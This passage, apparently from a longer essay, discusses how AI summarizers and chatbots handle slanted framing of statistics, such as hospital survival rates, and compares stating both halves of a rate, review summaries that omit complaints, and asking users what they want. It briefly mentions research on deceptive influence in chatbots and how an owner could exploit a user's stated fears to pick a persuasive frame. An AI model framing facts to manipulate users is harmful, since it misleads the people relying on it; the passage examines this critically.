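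When a source is slanted, keeping its frame passes the slant on to the reader. If the hospital wrote "90% survived" to attract patients, a faithful summary helps it attract them. Two sources may also frame the same rate in opposite ways, and then the system can't follow both. Liscio and colleagues also noticed that a model meant to preserve moral framing may add it to passages that had none.

An AI system can avoid choosing between two equivalent descriptions by stating both. A summary of the hospital's report could read "10 of 100 patients died and 90 survived", which keeps the number of patients and the hospital's order and is only three words longer than the report's own sentence. In a long document with dozens of rates, doubling every figure would make the summary hard to read, so a designer would have to decide which rates matter enough to state both ways. One half still has to come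 first, and a reader who sees both halves in every summary learns less about what each source emphasized.

Companies already make a related choice when they summarize product reviews. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* gives Apple's App Store and Amazon as examples of summaries with both positive and negative points, and CarMax and Newegg as examples of summaries with only positive points. Leaving out the complaints is worse than choosing an equivalent frame, because the reader can't work out the complaints from the praise.

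The third option is for the chatbot to ask the patient, before advising him, what worries him about the operation or whether he wants the figures for one year or five. Asking suits advice better than summaries, since a good recommendation depends on what he cares about. It also slows him down, which some researchers would count as an advantage. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that influence in chatbots has become so ordinary that people take part in it themselves, and suggest adding friction to protect users.

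Many people who are asked what they want to know will skip the question or give whatever answer gets them to the result. Others won't know what they want until they have seen the figures. The wording of the question can also favour one side, as in "Would you like to know how many patients survive?" A chatbot's owner can misuse the answers too, because a patient who says what frightens him reveals which frame would work on him. A designer who asks should therefore use the answer to decide which facts to include, and still give both halves of each rate, such as how many patients survive and how many die.
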